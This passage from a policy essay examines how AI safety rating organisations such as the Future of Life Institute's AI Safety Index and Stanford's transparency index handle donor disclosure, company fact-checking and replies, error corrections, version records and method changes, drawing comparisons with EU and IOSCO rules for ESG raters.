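That is enough to change close results. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. If Z.ai earned an A on both indicators and Alibaba Cloud an F on both, the indicators would add 0.13 to Z.ai's overall score and nothing to Alibaba Cloud's, so Alibaba Cloud would rank higher without them. Anthropic, which ranks first with 2.66, is 0.04 short of a B-. If the reviewers gave it no credit for the statement because none of its leaders had signed, a B- on that indicator alone would have raised its overall grade to a B-. On these assumptions, Anthropic's chief executive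 could have improved his company's grade by signing the statement, which the rater had organized.

Both indicators have some merit. Companies that answer the survey give the public information it would not otherwise have, and a chief executive who endorses a ban on superintelligence takes a public position against the company's commercial interest. But survey answers already help a company's score when they contain good evidence for other indicators, so rewarding companies for replying counts some of the same openness twice. It also gives them a reason to cooperate with this rater in particular, and the institute's president has cited their participation as a sign of the institute's influence.

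The superintelligence statement is a worse choice. A developer could test its models carefully, publish the results and still think a ban is bad policy. In that case the indicator would measure agreement with the institute. The Index already has an indicator on how openly companies discuss extreme risks, which counts statements their leaders have signed, whoever organized them. The superintelligence statement could be one piece of evidence there.

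Some reviewers are also connected to these statements. Stuart Russell signed the one on superintelligence, and Hardin quotes him defending it. David Krueger, according to his biography in the Index, initiated an earlier statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which the institute lists among its evidence on Anthropic's openness about extreme risks. It would be better for them not to grade companies on whether they supported these statements, even though both men presumably acted on sincere beliefs about AI and neither stands to make money if a company signs.

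The institute could solve most of this problem by publishing the two results without counting them toward the grade. If it does count them, it should state in the indicator's description that it organized the statement, and show whether removing both indicators changes any grade or rank.

### Donors who want privacy

The strongest objection to disclosing funders is that critics of powerful companies need money, and some donors will give only in private. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the US Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put almost 2,000 of the lists online. Some of the foundation's supporters had also faced threats. The Court held, six to three, that the rule burdened donors' freedom of association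 and that the state had not tailored it narrowly enough to its aim of preventing fraud.

Donors to AI safety groups have more recent reasons to worry. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. It asked about their funding, among other things, and said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind them. Encode and the Midas Project both replied that he did not fund them. A donor with no connection to Musk could still conclude that supporting a critic of OpenAI might put their name in a court file.

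This is a good argument against making raters publish every donor's name. California wanted the names of all major donors, whether or not it had reason to suspect them. Readers of a safety grade need much less, because a retired teacher who gives $10,000 to a rater has nothing to gain if Mistral gets an F. Raters can therefore be required to disclose only material interests, meaning those large enough and closely enough tied to the rated firms that they might affect a grade.

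A rater should set a rule in advance for which donors' interests are material, because if it decided case by case it would be tempted to overlook its most embarrassing donors. For example, it might name any donor who supplies more than 5% of its budget and who runs, works for or has a large investment in a rated firm or one of its competitors. It could report smaller gifts from such people as a total. Everyone else could remain anonymous, and the rater would state what share of its budget came from people it had checked against the rule.

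Some money reaches non-profits through intermediaries that hide the original donor even from the recipient. A rater cannot disclose an interest it doesn't know about, and a donor cannot pressure a rater as easily while anonymous. But the donor can privately reveal the gift later, when a grade is due. If a large part of a rater's budget comes from such sources, the rater should tell readers how much.

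If a donor with a large stake in a rated company insists on anonymity, the rater could publish the size of the gift and the name of the company, so that readers know which grade to treat with caution. If the donor refuses even that, the rater should turn down the money.

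## Letting rated firms check facts, reply and complain

A rater with no conflicts of interest can still misread a document or overlook one, and the company it is grading will often be the first to notice. The company also wants a better grade, so the rater has to listen to it without letting it decide the result. This is easier if the rater separates five forms of participation that people often run together:

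| Form | What the company can do | Who decides the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn before publication that a grade is coming | The rater |
| Fact-checking | See the evidence about itself and point out errors | The rater |
| Published reply | Have its answer appear beside the grade | The rater |
| Complaint | Ask someone who did not set the grade to check how the rater reached it | The rater |
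| Veto | Block or change a grade it dislikes | The company |

Giving a company notice and publishing its reply inform the company and readers, but don't change the evidence or the grade. Fact-checking can change the evidence, and a complaint can change the grade. In both cases, the rater decides whether the company is right, using a method it has already published.

A veto is different because it makes the grades misleading even if the rater is honest. Suppose five companies deserve an A, a B, a C, a D and an F, and each can block its own grade. The companies with the D and the F would probably block theirs. Readers would then see an average of B, when the average of all five is a C.

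Raters can also give companies a veto without meaning to. If a rater waits to publish until every company is satisfied, any one company can delay the ratings for all of them. If it leaves out companies that decline to cooperate, a company that expects a bad grade can avoid it by declining.

### What EU law gives rated companies

Article 15(12) of the European Union's ESG rating regulation requires a rater to notify a company at least two full working days before first issuing a rating of it, so that the company can point out factual errors. If the company asks, the rater must also provide, free of charge, the relevant data it has collected, estimated or calculated about the company, with an overview of its sources and the date of the last update. The article does not mention showing the company its draft rating.

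Recital 12 calls this "a pure fact-checking tool" and adds that companies should never be able to influence the method or the outcome. Taken literally, these statements are hard to reconcile, since correcting an error may well change a rating. The sensible reading is that a company may correct facts, and the rater then applies its method to them, but the company may not bargain over the result.

The duty to notify covers the first rating but not later updates. That rule would work poorly for the AI Safety Index, because each edition relies on new evidence. An AI safety rater should give notice before each edition, and a week or two would be more realistic than two days.

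Article 19 requires raters to publish a procedure for complaints from rated companies and from users of the ratings. A complaint can concern:

- the sources of data, factual errors and other mistakes;
- how the rater applied its method to the company;
- whether the rating is representative of the company.

The third ground is broad, since a company that calls its rating unrepresentative is almost saying it deserves a better one. Investigators must have had no part in the rating, and the rater must normally tell the complainant what they found. The investigators can be the rater's employees, so they need not be independent of the organization, only of the analyst.

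A one-person rater cannot do even this alone, but could ask someone at another rater to investigate a complaint. The Future of Life Institute could appoint someone from outside the Index team. In either case, the investigator should check whether the rater followed its method and leave any regrading to the original graders, so that firms can't use complaints to seek a more generous reviewer.

Under Article 20, other stakeholders can send a rater "reasoned concerns" if they give their names and positions. All but small raters must try to reply within 30 working days. This is useful because a company has very little reason to report errors that raise its grade, but a researcher or former employee might report them.

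IOSCO's voluntary recommendations go further than the EU's rules in some respects. IOSCO suggests that raters tell companies the main grounds for a rating before publishing it and give them time to point out factual errors. It also suggests that raters fill in their questionnaires with public information beforehand, so that a company only has to confirm or correct it.

The EU does not give companies a right to have a reply published, but a published reply is probably the easiest of the four for an AI safety rater to offer. The rater only has to set a word limit and a deadline, and link to the reply beside the grade. If the company's answer appears only in a newspaper article, a reader who looks up the grade a year later may never find it.

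### Three editions of the Stanford index

Stanford's transparency index has the best-documented exchanges with AI developers. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) describes how the first two editions worked. In 2023, the researchers searched for public information about ten developers, and two researchers independently scored each developer on 100 indicators. They then sent each developer its scores and allowed two weeks to contest them. The published scores averaged 37 out of 100.

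For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked developers to submit their own reports on the same 100 indicators, and 14 of the 19 they contacted agreed. After scoring the reports, the researchers discussed the results with the developers for several weeks by email and video call. The developers' reports included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The startup Writer, for example, disclosed the carbon emissions from training its model.

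The average rose to 58. Bommasani and colleagues attribute 14.2 of those points to new information, without which the average would have been about 44. Much of the improvement since 2023 therefore came from the exchange, although the researchers had also changed which developers they covered.

In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues contacted submitted reports, so the researchers wrote reports for six others. The researchers sent all 13 companies their draft scores with a justification for each and asked for a first response within a week. They report that companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and that scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, gained the most, with 19 points. The final average for the 13 companies was 40.69, on a revised and stricter set of indicators.

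The average gain of 9.71 points appears to cover only the seven companies that wrote their own reports, not all 13. Scores are whole numbers, so an average over 13 companies could be 9.69 or 9.77 but not 9.71, while a total of 68 points across seven companies gives 9.71. If the other six gained nothing, the exchange raised the average score for all 13 from about 35.5 to 40.7.

These gains combine corrections with clarifications and new disclosures, so they don't measure how many mistakes the researchers made. But they do suggest that a rater's internal checks are not enough. Two researchers had scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, the highest rate of any edition, yet the companies still had a great deal to add.

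A safety rater should not copy the whole procedure. Stanford CRFM created the index partly to encourage developers to share more information, so a company that publishes something new after seeing a low draft score serves that purpose. But a company that writes a whistleblowing policy after seeing a draft grade of D has not shown that it protected whistleblowers during the period the rater is grading. A safety rater should therefore set a cutoff date before it sends out drafts, and afterward accept only evidence of what was already in place by that date.

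The 2024 edition also shows how easily a rating process can give companies a veto. Companies had to approve the release of their reports, which contained their own disclosures and marked those the researchers had found insufficient. A company can reasonably control the release of information it has never published, but researchers should not need its approval to publish their judgements.

In addition, the researchers scored only the developers that submitted reports. Cohere and Inflection, both scored in 2023, declined and received no scores in 2024. The 2025 edition partly fixed this by scoring six important companies that had not submitted reports, including Anthropic and xAI. But Microsoft, which had a score in 2024, declined to take part in 2025 and got no score.

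### Why a survey is not a right of reply

The Future of Life Institute's survey comes at an earlier stage. Of the 35 questions in the 2026 version, 16 concerned whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams. The five companies that answered did not know what evidence the institute's staff had gathered or how the reviewers would interpret it, so they could not correct mistakes in either.

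A chance to reply matters most when the evidence comes from press reports. The Future of Life Institute reports that its reviewers criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The institute's survey has no section on military use. The institute quotes public comments by Anthropic's chief executive about a strike, but a reply from the company to the reviewers' criticism would have been more useful to readers, and would not have obliged the reviewers to change the grade.

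The institute's description of its method does not mention showing companies the evidence or their grades before publication, though it may do so informally. It gave the grading sheets to its reviewers on June 3, the same day it stopped collecting evidence. If it had first given each company a week to check its own entries, the companies could have corrected errors before the reviewers began grading. SaferAI grades only published safety frameworks, so it has fewer facts to get wrong, but a company could still point to a passage that SaferAI's researchers had overlooked.

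Ranking Digital Rights grades internet and telephone companies on how well their policies protect users' privacy and freedom of expression, and it makes feedback from those companies a formal stage of its research. Its researchers score each company, check one another's work and compare the results across companies. They then send each company its preliminary results and invite comments by a deadline. Staff decide which comments justify a change, then compare all the companies again before settling the final scores.

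The second comparison is a good safeguard against one-sided corrections. If one company persuades the staff to read an indicator more generously, the staff can apply the same reading to companies that did not comment. The Stanford researchers did something similar in 2025, when they changed a few scores to make their standards consistent across companies.

There is some evidence that a rater can consult companies and still put pressure on them. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study by Lauren Kogen of Ranking Digital Rights, which gets feedback from the companies it ranks. Kogen reviewed the organization's internal documents and interviewed representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups about its 2018 ranking. She concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies, though her study did not isolate the effect of the feedback stage.

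### Secret evidence, delay and silence

A developer may tell a rater that its practices are better than its public documents suggest, and offer to prove it in confidence. Some companies told the Stanford researchers that they were much more open with their customers than they could be with the public. The researchers counted only public disclosures, because anyone can use them and the researchers can verify them. A safety rater should also not raise a grade because of secret evidence, since readers could not check it and the company would choose which documents the rater saw. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the company can let an auditor examine it, and the rater can cite the auditor's published conclusion.

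A rater should not, however, publish a statement that secret evidence shows to be false. Suppose a draft states that a company has no whistleblowing policy, and the company privately shows the rater one that it refuses to publish. The rater can change "has no policy" to "has not published a policy" without giving the company credit for a document that the public cannot read.

A company can sometimes disclose enough to satisfy an indicator without revealing sensitive details. One of Stanford's 2025 indicators covers how a developer prevents theft of its models. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies disclosed enough to earn the point. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information.

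A company can also stall by asking for more time or promising documents that never arrive. Fixed deadlines deal with most of this. In 2025, the Stanford researchers gave companies four weeks to prepare their reports and up to two more on request. A safety rater should announce its dates at the start, apply them to everyone and publish on schedule, noting any facts still in dispute. It will have to correct any real errors found after publication.

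Some companies never answer. The rater should still send them the draft, as the Stanford researchers did with the six companies that submitted no reports. It should also grade them and state beside each grade that the company did not respond, since silence does not prove that the draft is right.

It should also search for evidence a second time, because nobody at the company will point out what the first search missed. For those six companies, the Stanford researchers had an AI agent repeat their manual search. For an average of 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed, and for an average of eight, it missed information that they had found. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts had to check its findings. A second search would still help protect a silent company from losing credit for something it had already published.

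### Disputes about the method

Other complaints are about what a rating measures rather than whether its facts are right. In an October 2023 critique of the first Stanford index, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that releases open models, argued that the index distorted the idea of transparency because many indicators were about running a commercial product rather than disclosing how a model was made. For example, the index scored BLOOMZ, an open model from a research collaboration, partly on whether users could appeal if the developer found that they had broken its usage policy. That indicator makes sense for a company selling access to a chatbot but is odd for a model that anyone can download.

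The criticism seems fair for some indicators, but all three developers with open models were among the top four in 2023. If the index was biased against open models, the bias was too small to put those developers behind most of their commercial rivals.

Fact-checking could not have settled this dispute, because EleutherAI objected to the questions as well as the answers. A right of reply limited to rated companies would not have covered EleutherAI, which was not one of the ten developers in the index. The EU's procedure for reasoned concerns is a better model here, because ungraded critics may also have useful comments on a method.

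In 2024, several rated companies raised related objections, asking the researchers to mark certain indicators as "Not Applicable" because of their business models. The researchers refused because each indicator had to be scored yes or no, but they listed the problem among the index's limitations. This was reasonable, because scores would not be comparable if each company could remove the indicators that did not suit it, and readers who know about the objection can make allowances for it.

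It is best to argue about a method before scoring, when no one has a score to defend. For the 2025 edition of the index, outside reviewers and the advisory board commented on the new indicators in March and April, and the researchers first approached the companies in late April. The researchers had also changed some questions, partly because of earlier conversations with companies. They now ask for a developer's five largest data sources of each type instead of every source, because companies had disclosed nothing in response to some of the broader questions.

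Such changes are in tension with the EU's principle that rated companies should never influence methods. That principle makes sense when a company wants to change the rating it is about to receive, but it seems too strict for suggestions that a rater considers between editions and applies to everyone. Still, a series of reasonable requests to require less of companies could produce an index that every company can pass. A rater should therefore publish companies' suggestions and say which ones it adopted.

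Mistral's complaint about open models could go through the same process. The Future of Life Institute could publish it with a short answer and ask its reviewers and outside experts about the indicator before the next edition.

### Do reply rights favor companies with large policy teams?

Checking a draft takes staff time, and Google can assign far more people to it than a startup can. Letting firms reply might therefore give the largest companies the best grades.

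Some evidence supports this worry. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and they acknowledge that scores depend considerably on companies' effort. The three lowest-scoring companies, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI, had not submitted reports. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy to prepare a report. But companies that choose to take part may already be more open, so the comparison does not show how many points the effort itself added.

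Larger companies also don't necessarily put in more effort. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. Writer and AI21 Labs are far smaller than Amazon, Google and Meta, which also submitted reports but finished in the middle. Large companies have their own difficulties, since a disclosure may need approval from lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives. Not every company that didn't submit a report did badly. OpenAI submitted one and Anthropic didn't, yet Anthropic earned a point on all but two of the indicators on which OpenAI earned one.

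Abolishing reply rights would not remove the advantage of size, because a large company could still complain to journalists or to the rater's funders. A small company would have fewer ways to get an error in its grade fixed. It would be better for the rater to make checking easier by sending every company a short, prefilled draft and accepting a one-line email with a link as a correction.

Raters could also measure the problem by publishing each company's score before and after it commented. For 2025, Wan and colleagues report the average, median and largest gains. With a figure for every company, readers could see whether the companies with the most staff gained the most points, and the rater would have a reason to recheck any score that rose unusually far.

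## Versions, corrections and changes to past grades

Companies can catch many errors before a rater publishes, but grades keep changing afterward. A rater collects new evidence, rewrites its indicators, fixes mistakes and sometimes alters old scores. Readers who see a C+ become a C need to know which of these happened, because some of them say nothing about the company. There are four main kinds of revision:

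| Revision | What happens | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| New edition | The rater grades a later period on newer evidence, and the old grades stand | The edition's name, its evidence cut-off date, and earlier editions kept online |
| Change of method | The rater alters its indicators, scoring rules, weights, graders or way of combining marks | A version number for the method, and a list of changes with reasons and effects |
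| Factual correction | The rater fixes a wrong statement about a company | A dated entry in a change log, with the old and new wording |
| Restatement | The rater changes a grade it has already published for a past period | Both grades, the reason for the change, and an archived copy of the earlier version |

One event can involve several of these. A new edition often brings a change of method, and correcting a fact in an old edition may require a restatement. The rater should then record each change separately.

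Version numbers make changes to a report easy to follow. A rater might call the first published file 1.0, move to 1.1 when it corrects the wording, and move to 2.0 if any grade changes. Two people who cite version 1.1 then know they have read the same document.

The EU's ESG rating regulation partly covers changes to methods and ratings. Article 15(8) requires raters to review their methods every year, and Article 15(14) lets them change a rating only in line with their published method. An analyst who comes to distrust a company therefore cannot lower its rating unless the method supports the change. Article 18 makes raters keep their records for five years, so ESMA can reconstruct an old rating from the evidence behind it. These rules do not clearly stop a rater from publishing a new method and then applying it to past years, which can do a lot of damage.

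### How Refinitiv's past scores changed

Refinitiv is one of the leading ESG raters, and by 2021 more than 1,500 academic articles had used or mentioned its scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, Berg, Fabisik and Sautner (2021) compared copies of these scores that they had downloaded at different times. If Refinitiv had not changed past scores, a company's score for 2013 would have been the same in every copy.

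They first compared a copy from September 2018 with one from September 2020, using the scores for 2011 to 2017 in both. In April 2020, Refinitiv had introduced a new method, which it announced, and had applied it to old scores as well as new ones. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. The order of companies also changed, and only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one copy were in the top tenth of the other.

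Refinitiv explained the new method only in general terms. Under one new rule, companies that did not report on certain measures received zero for them instead of 0.5. Either rule is defensible, but applying the new one to 2011 gave companies a larger penalty for not reporting than they had received originally.

The changes also affected research results. Many studies test whether companies with high ESG scores later earn higher returns for shareholders. In the original data, Berg and colleagues found practically no link between environmental and social scores and later returns, with a coefficient of 0.001 and a t-statistic of 0.06. In the rewritten data, the same test gave a coefficient of 0.031 and a t-statistic of 2.43. (Researchers usually treat a t-statistic above about 2 as unlikely to be due to chance.) A company whose score was one standard deviation higher now seemed to earn shareholders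 an extra 0.94 percentage points a year. Investors could not have earned that extra return by following the scores, because the rewritten scores did not exist yet.

Berg and colleagues suspect a commercial motive, since investors pay for ESG scores and prefer ones that predict returns. In the rewritten data, companies whose shares had done well in a given year tended to get higher environmental and social scores for that year. A spokesperson for the provider rejected the study's claims, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* The pattern fits the motive but doesn't prove it, because a new method could produce it by accident, for example if companies that report little also tend to have weaker share prices.

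The second comparison covered only six weeks, from 9 February to 23 March 2021. In that time, 86% of the scores for 2011 to 2017 changed, mostly by small amounts and without any announcement, although the underlying data had changed for only 6%. Some of these changes may be harmless, because Refinitiv's scores are percentile ranks and a correction to one company's data can move its competitors' scores. But without a change log, customers could not tell these side effects from deliberate changes. A rater that grades against absolute standards, as the Future of Life Institute says its AI Safety Index does, avoids such side effects, since correcting a fact about Meta should not change Mistral's grade.

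In March 2020, Refinitiv told its customers that it would treat scores more than three years old as "definitive", but a change the next month applied to scores as far back as 2011. In January 2021, it began offering scores as they had stood on earlier dates, but as an additional subscription. Berg and colleagues could do their study only because they had saved their own copies of earlier scores.

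AI safety raters may be tempted to change their old grades to look prescient. If a company with a B had a serious accident, a rater could quietly lower the old B to a D and later claim that its grades had given warning. An archived copy held by somebody else prevents this. The Future of Life Institute already takes this precaution with other people's data. It used the Arena leaderboard to choose companies for the Summer 2026 Index, and it links to a publicly archived copy of the rankings from the day it used them. It could archive its own scorecards in the same way, at almost no cost.

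### OpenAI's fall from C+ to C

OpenAI scored 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 edition and 2.28 in Summer 2026, a fall of 0.03. The institute appears to round scores down, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C. A C is worth 0.3 less than a C+ on the grade-point scale, which makes the fall in the letter grade ten times as large as the fall in the score.

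The scores from the last three editions, including the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 results, give a better picture:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
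| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

OpenAI received a C in both summer editions, but its score was 0.18 higher in the second. The institute's Summer 2026 table shows each company's previous letter grade, with an arrow if the letter changed, but not its previous score. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points from the previous edition, and it has a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's fell by 0.07 and Alibaba Cloud's by 0.11, but neither company has an arrow.

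One reviewer could have reversed OpenAI's change of grade. If only two reviewers graded information sharing and one of them had given OpenAI a B instead of a B-, OpenAI's score for that domain would have risen by 0.15 and its overall score by 0.025, enough for a C+. The institute does not publish how many reviewers graded each domain, so readers cannot tell how much the grade depended on any one reviewer.

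OpenAI's grades in the six domains changed much more than its overall score. OpenAI fell in risk assessment (B to C+), governance (C+ to C) and information sharing (B to B-), and rose in current harms (C- to C) and existential safety (D to D+). Its grade for safety frameworks stayed at C+.

The fall in risk assessment is the most puzzling, because the institute says that OpenAI now leads that domain. Anthropic also fell from a B to a C+ there, and six of the eight companies graded in both editions received a lower letter grade, although the titles of the domain's six indicators did not change. The companies may have tested their models less thoroughly. The panel may also have become stricter or expected more testing as the models became more capable.

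### Separating conduct from measurement

Several other things changed between the two editions:

- **Indicators:** The institute added two, on major safety incidents and military use, both in current harms.
- **Reviewers:** Robert Trager joined the panel, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left it. The institute's account of its method welcomes Trager and calls the panel largely unchanged, but does not mention the departures.
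- **Evidence:** The cut-off date moved from 8 November 2025 to 3 June 2026.
- **Guidance:** The institute gave reviewers summaries of AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as background, in addition to the EU's code of practice.

The new indicators probably explain little of OpenAI's fall, because its grade for current harms rose, though it might have risen further without them. The reviewers had also apparently been counting incidents before an indicator covered them. When the institute released the Winter 2025 edition, Cumming attributed the lower scores for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, although no indicator in that domain covered incidents at the time.

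The institute could separate most of these effects using material it already has or could easily collect. Six reviewers served on both panels, so it could remove the effect of changes in membership by publishing each company's score in both editions using only those reviewers' grades. It could also mark which evidence in its grading sheets is new since the previous cut-off, so readers could see what OpenAI had done in the intervening seven months.

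Whenever the institute adds indicators to a domain, it could ask reviewers to grade the domain twice, with and without the new indicators. The difference would show how much the new indicators affected the grade.

A stricter panel is harder to detect, but a rater could check for one by asking reviewers to regrade a few old evidence sheets without seeing the original grades. If they gave OpenAI's evidence from November 2025 a C+ for risk assessment instead of the original B, the reviewers' standards would have changed, and readers should not blame OpenAI for the whole drop in its grade. This check would work best with new members, because reviewers from the earlier panel might remember their grades.

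The easiest improvement would be to print the previous score beside the new one. The institute could also use arrows only for changes larger than a margin it announces in advance, such as 0.1.

### Errors in the Index

The Summer 2026 report contains several small errors besides the two different grades for OpenAI. One passage says the institute evaluated nine companies, then introduces a list of all nine with the words "The eight companies include". The Winter 2025 report used the same words when there were eight, so the institute probably forgot to update the sentence.

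The summary of existential safety says that "No company exceeds C-", but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The sentence is literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that at least one company got a C-. The Winter 2025 report had said that no company scored above a D, so anyone comparing the two statements would conclude that the top grade had risen two steps, from a D to a C-, when it had risen only one, to a D+.

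The Future of Life Institute does not seem to have corrected this publicly. The sentence is still on its web page for the Index and in the two-page summary. The web page gives the right number of companies but has no correction notice or change log. The full report is dated only "July 2026" and has no version number, so a reader who downloads it cannot tell whether it is the original file or a later one.

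The web page invites readers to email corrections, but they cannot see whether anyone has reported an error or what the institute decided. A public log would show both, and the entry for the existential safety sentence could be short: "Version 1.1: The key findings said that no company exceeded C- in existential safety. The highest grade was D+. No grades have changed."

The dates of the Winter 2025 edition are also confusing. The Future of Life Institute released it on 2 December 2025, according to Cumming, but the institute's website gives 13 December as the date it both published and last updated the two-page summary. An earlier copy of the summary, the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), has 1 December in its file name. Its overall and domain grades match those on the edition's web page and in the full report, which is dated only "December 2025", so the institute does not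 appear to have restated any grades since the release. It may have changed some of the text, but the website does not include even a one-line note specifying what it updated, which would have resolved the question.

The Future of Life Institute deserves credit for keeping its old editions online. Its Winter 2025 page directs readers to the latest edition, and the grades on that page were the same in August 2026 as in March.

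A public list of errors would probably help hostile companies discredit a rater a little, since a company with an F could quote the list instead of discussing its missing safety framework. But the company could find many of the errors anyway, and the list shows how few of them affected a grade. A rater that corrects errors silently also risks much worse publicity if somebody has saved the old version.

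### When to restate an old grade

A rater should restate a grade if it misread evidence available by the cut-off date or made a calculation error. It should do the same if a company gave it false information, because otherwise the company would keep a grade it obtained by deception.

New evidence about a period that has already been graded is harder to handle. Suppose a whistleblower reveals in 2027 that a company skipped important tests in early 2026. The company's Summer 2026 grade was a judgement on what outsiders knew that June, so it seems better for the rater to leave it unchanged, add a dated note about the revelation, and count the skipped tests in the next edition. Readers can then see what the rater thought at the time and judge how often its high grades went to companies that later proved careless.

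### Changed indicators and stale ratings

Changes of method can make it almost impossible to compare grades over time. The Future of Life Institute's first edition, in 2024, used 42 indicators to grade six companies. The Winter 2025 edition used 35 indicators and the Summer 2026 edition used 37, and only four of the seven original reviewers were still on the panel. The institute says it keeps the indicators largely stable so readers can follow companies over time, which fairly describes the last two editions but not the whole series.

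Stanford's transparency index had the same problem in 2025, when its researchers made several indicators harder. Scoring even a few companies on both the old and new indicators would help readers compare the 2025 scores with earlier ones.

SaferAI changed both its scale and what it assessed when it moved from rating risk management out of 5 to scoring written frameworks in percentages. Anthropic's 34% from 2025 would convert to 1.7 out of 5, but that number can't be meaningfully compared with a 2024 rating. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, so any difference from earlier scores could reflect changes in the frameworks or in the scoring.

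Because SaferAI now grades documents, it can tell more easily than the Future of Life Institute how much of a change in score comes from new criteria and how much from a company's new framework. An old framework does not change, so the researchers can score it again under the new criteria. Suppose a company's old framework scored 30% under the old criteria and 24% under the new ones, and its new framework scores 33% under the new criteria. The published score would rise by only 3 points, but the 24% score shows that stricter criteria lowered it by 6 points and a better framework raised it by 9.

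A rating can also mislead if nobody updates it. AI Lab Watch was last updated in September 2025, but people searching for how safe a company is now may still find its scores. Even an active rater's grades go out of date quickly. The Winter 2025 edition came out less than four weeks after its evidence cut-off, and the institute already had to warn readers that the edition did not cover new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. A rater that stops updating its scores should say so at the top of the page, beside the date of its last evidence.

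Old ratings can still be useful to other raters. For the Summer 2026 Index, the institute used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research, then added later papers and companies that the site had not covered. This is a sensible way to reuse an outdated source, and the institute disclosed when the site was last updated. But the institute's staff had to decide which newer papers counted as safety research, and they may have been stricter or more lenient than Zach Stein-Perlman was. If so, a company could appear to publish more or less research after September 2025 only because different people decided which papers to count.

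### Comparability and keeping up with AI

An AI safety rater cannot keep its method fixed for long, even though that would be the simplest way to keep grades comparable. The institute added its indicator on military use in an edition that reported four leading companies dropping their bans on it. If the Index had kept only its 35 old indicators, it would have been easier to compare with the previous edition, but it would have had no obvious place for that change. Old indicators also stop distinguishing between companies once every company satisfies them.

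A rater can reduce the conflict by keeping a core set of indicators fixed for several years and publishing a separate score for them. New indicators could appear for one edition without counting toward the grade, which would give companies and critics time to find problems with them. The institute publishes two editions a year, so it could also limit method changes to one of them. Readers could then compare at least one pair of consecutive editions each year that used the same method.

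A rater that keeps its standard fixed must still decide what that standard means as the technology changes. According to the institute, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. A company might apply the same tests and safeguards to such a system as it did to a much weaker one two years earlier. Its grade should then stay the same if the rater is grading what the company does, but fall if the rater is grading whether the company does enough.

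The institute says its absolute standards hold companies to the same expectations regardless of their size or location, but it doesn't say whether those standards stay the same over time. Grading whether a company does enough is probably more useful, since readers mainly want to know how well it is handling the dangers it creates now. But when a grade falls only because a company's models have become more dangerous, the rater should say so beside the grade and explain that the company's practices have not become worse.

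## Voluntary codes and outside reviews of raters

Everything recommended so far, from a published rounding rule to a change log, depends on raters being willing to do it. Even without a law, outsiders can ask raters to sign a code of conduct, review their work against a published standard, or refuse to cite grades from work that doesn't meet one. There is some experience with each approach in ESG ratings and university rankings, and the results have not been encouraging for codes that nobody checks.

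### A code for ESG raters

In November 2022, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned the International Capital Market Association (ICMA), a trade body for financial firms, and the International Regulatory Strategy Group to bring the industry together and turn IOSCO's recommendations into a voluntary code. The aim was "to maintain momentum" while the government considered legislation, according to the FCA's *Code of Conduct for ESG data and ratings providers*.

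The result was the ESG Data and Ratings Working Group's *Code of Conduct for ESG Ratings and Data Products Providers* (2023), which ICMA now owns. Raters had a large part in writing it. Two of the four co-chairs came from Moody's and the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), and the group's members included MSCI, S&P Global and Sustainalytics, along with banks, investors and the mining company Anglo American.

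| Principle | What a signatory should do, among other things |
|---|---|
| Governance | Give staff clear roles in producing and overseeing ratings |
| Quality | Use a defined method, review it regularly, and communicate changes and their potential effects |
| Conflicts of interest | Identify conflicts, then remove them or manage and disclose them |
| Transparency | Publish enough about the method for users to understand how it produced a rating |
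| Confidentiality | Protect non-public information that companies supply |
| Engagement | Give companies a contact point, and let companies and users point out factual errors |

These principles cover all four of the duties proposed for AI safety raters, at least in part, and they use "should" where IOSCO wrote that raters "could consider". But their qualifications give signatories a lot of discretion. What a signatory publishes about its method "may include" its weights and its treatment of missing information, so it may also leave them out. It should, "where feasible and appropriate", tell companies that it is assessing them. The principles don't cover changes to past scores, so LSEG, which has owned Refinitiv since 2021, would be expected to announce a new method but not to leave the old scores unchanged.

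### What a signature is worth

ICMA's *DRWG Code of Conduct for ESG Ratings and Data Products Providers* is looser than Japan's "comply or explain" code, which requires signatories to give reasons for departing from a principle. ICMA's signatories only have to publish a statement, in any format, explaining how they apply the principles and review it at least once a year. Raters have six months after signing to put the principles into practice, and sellers of ESG data have twelve.

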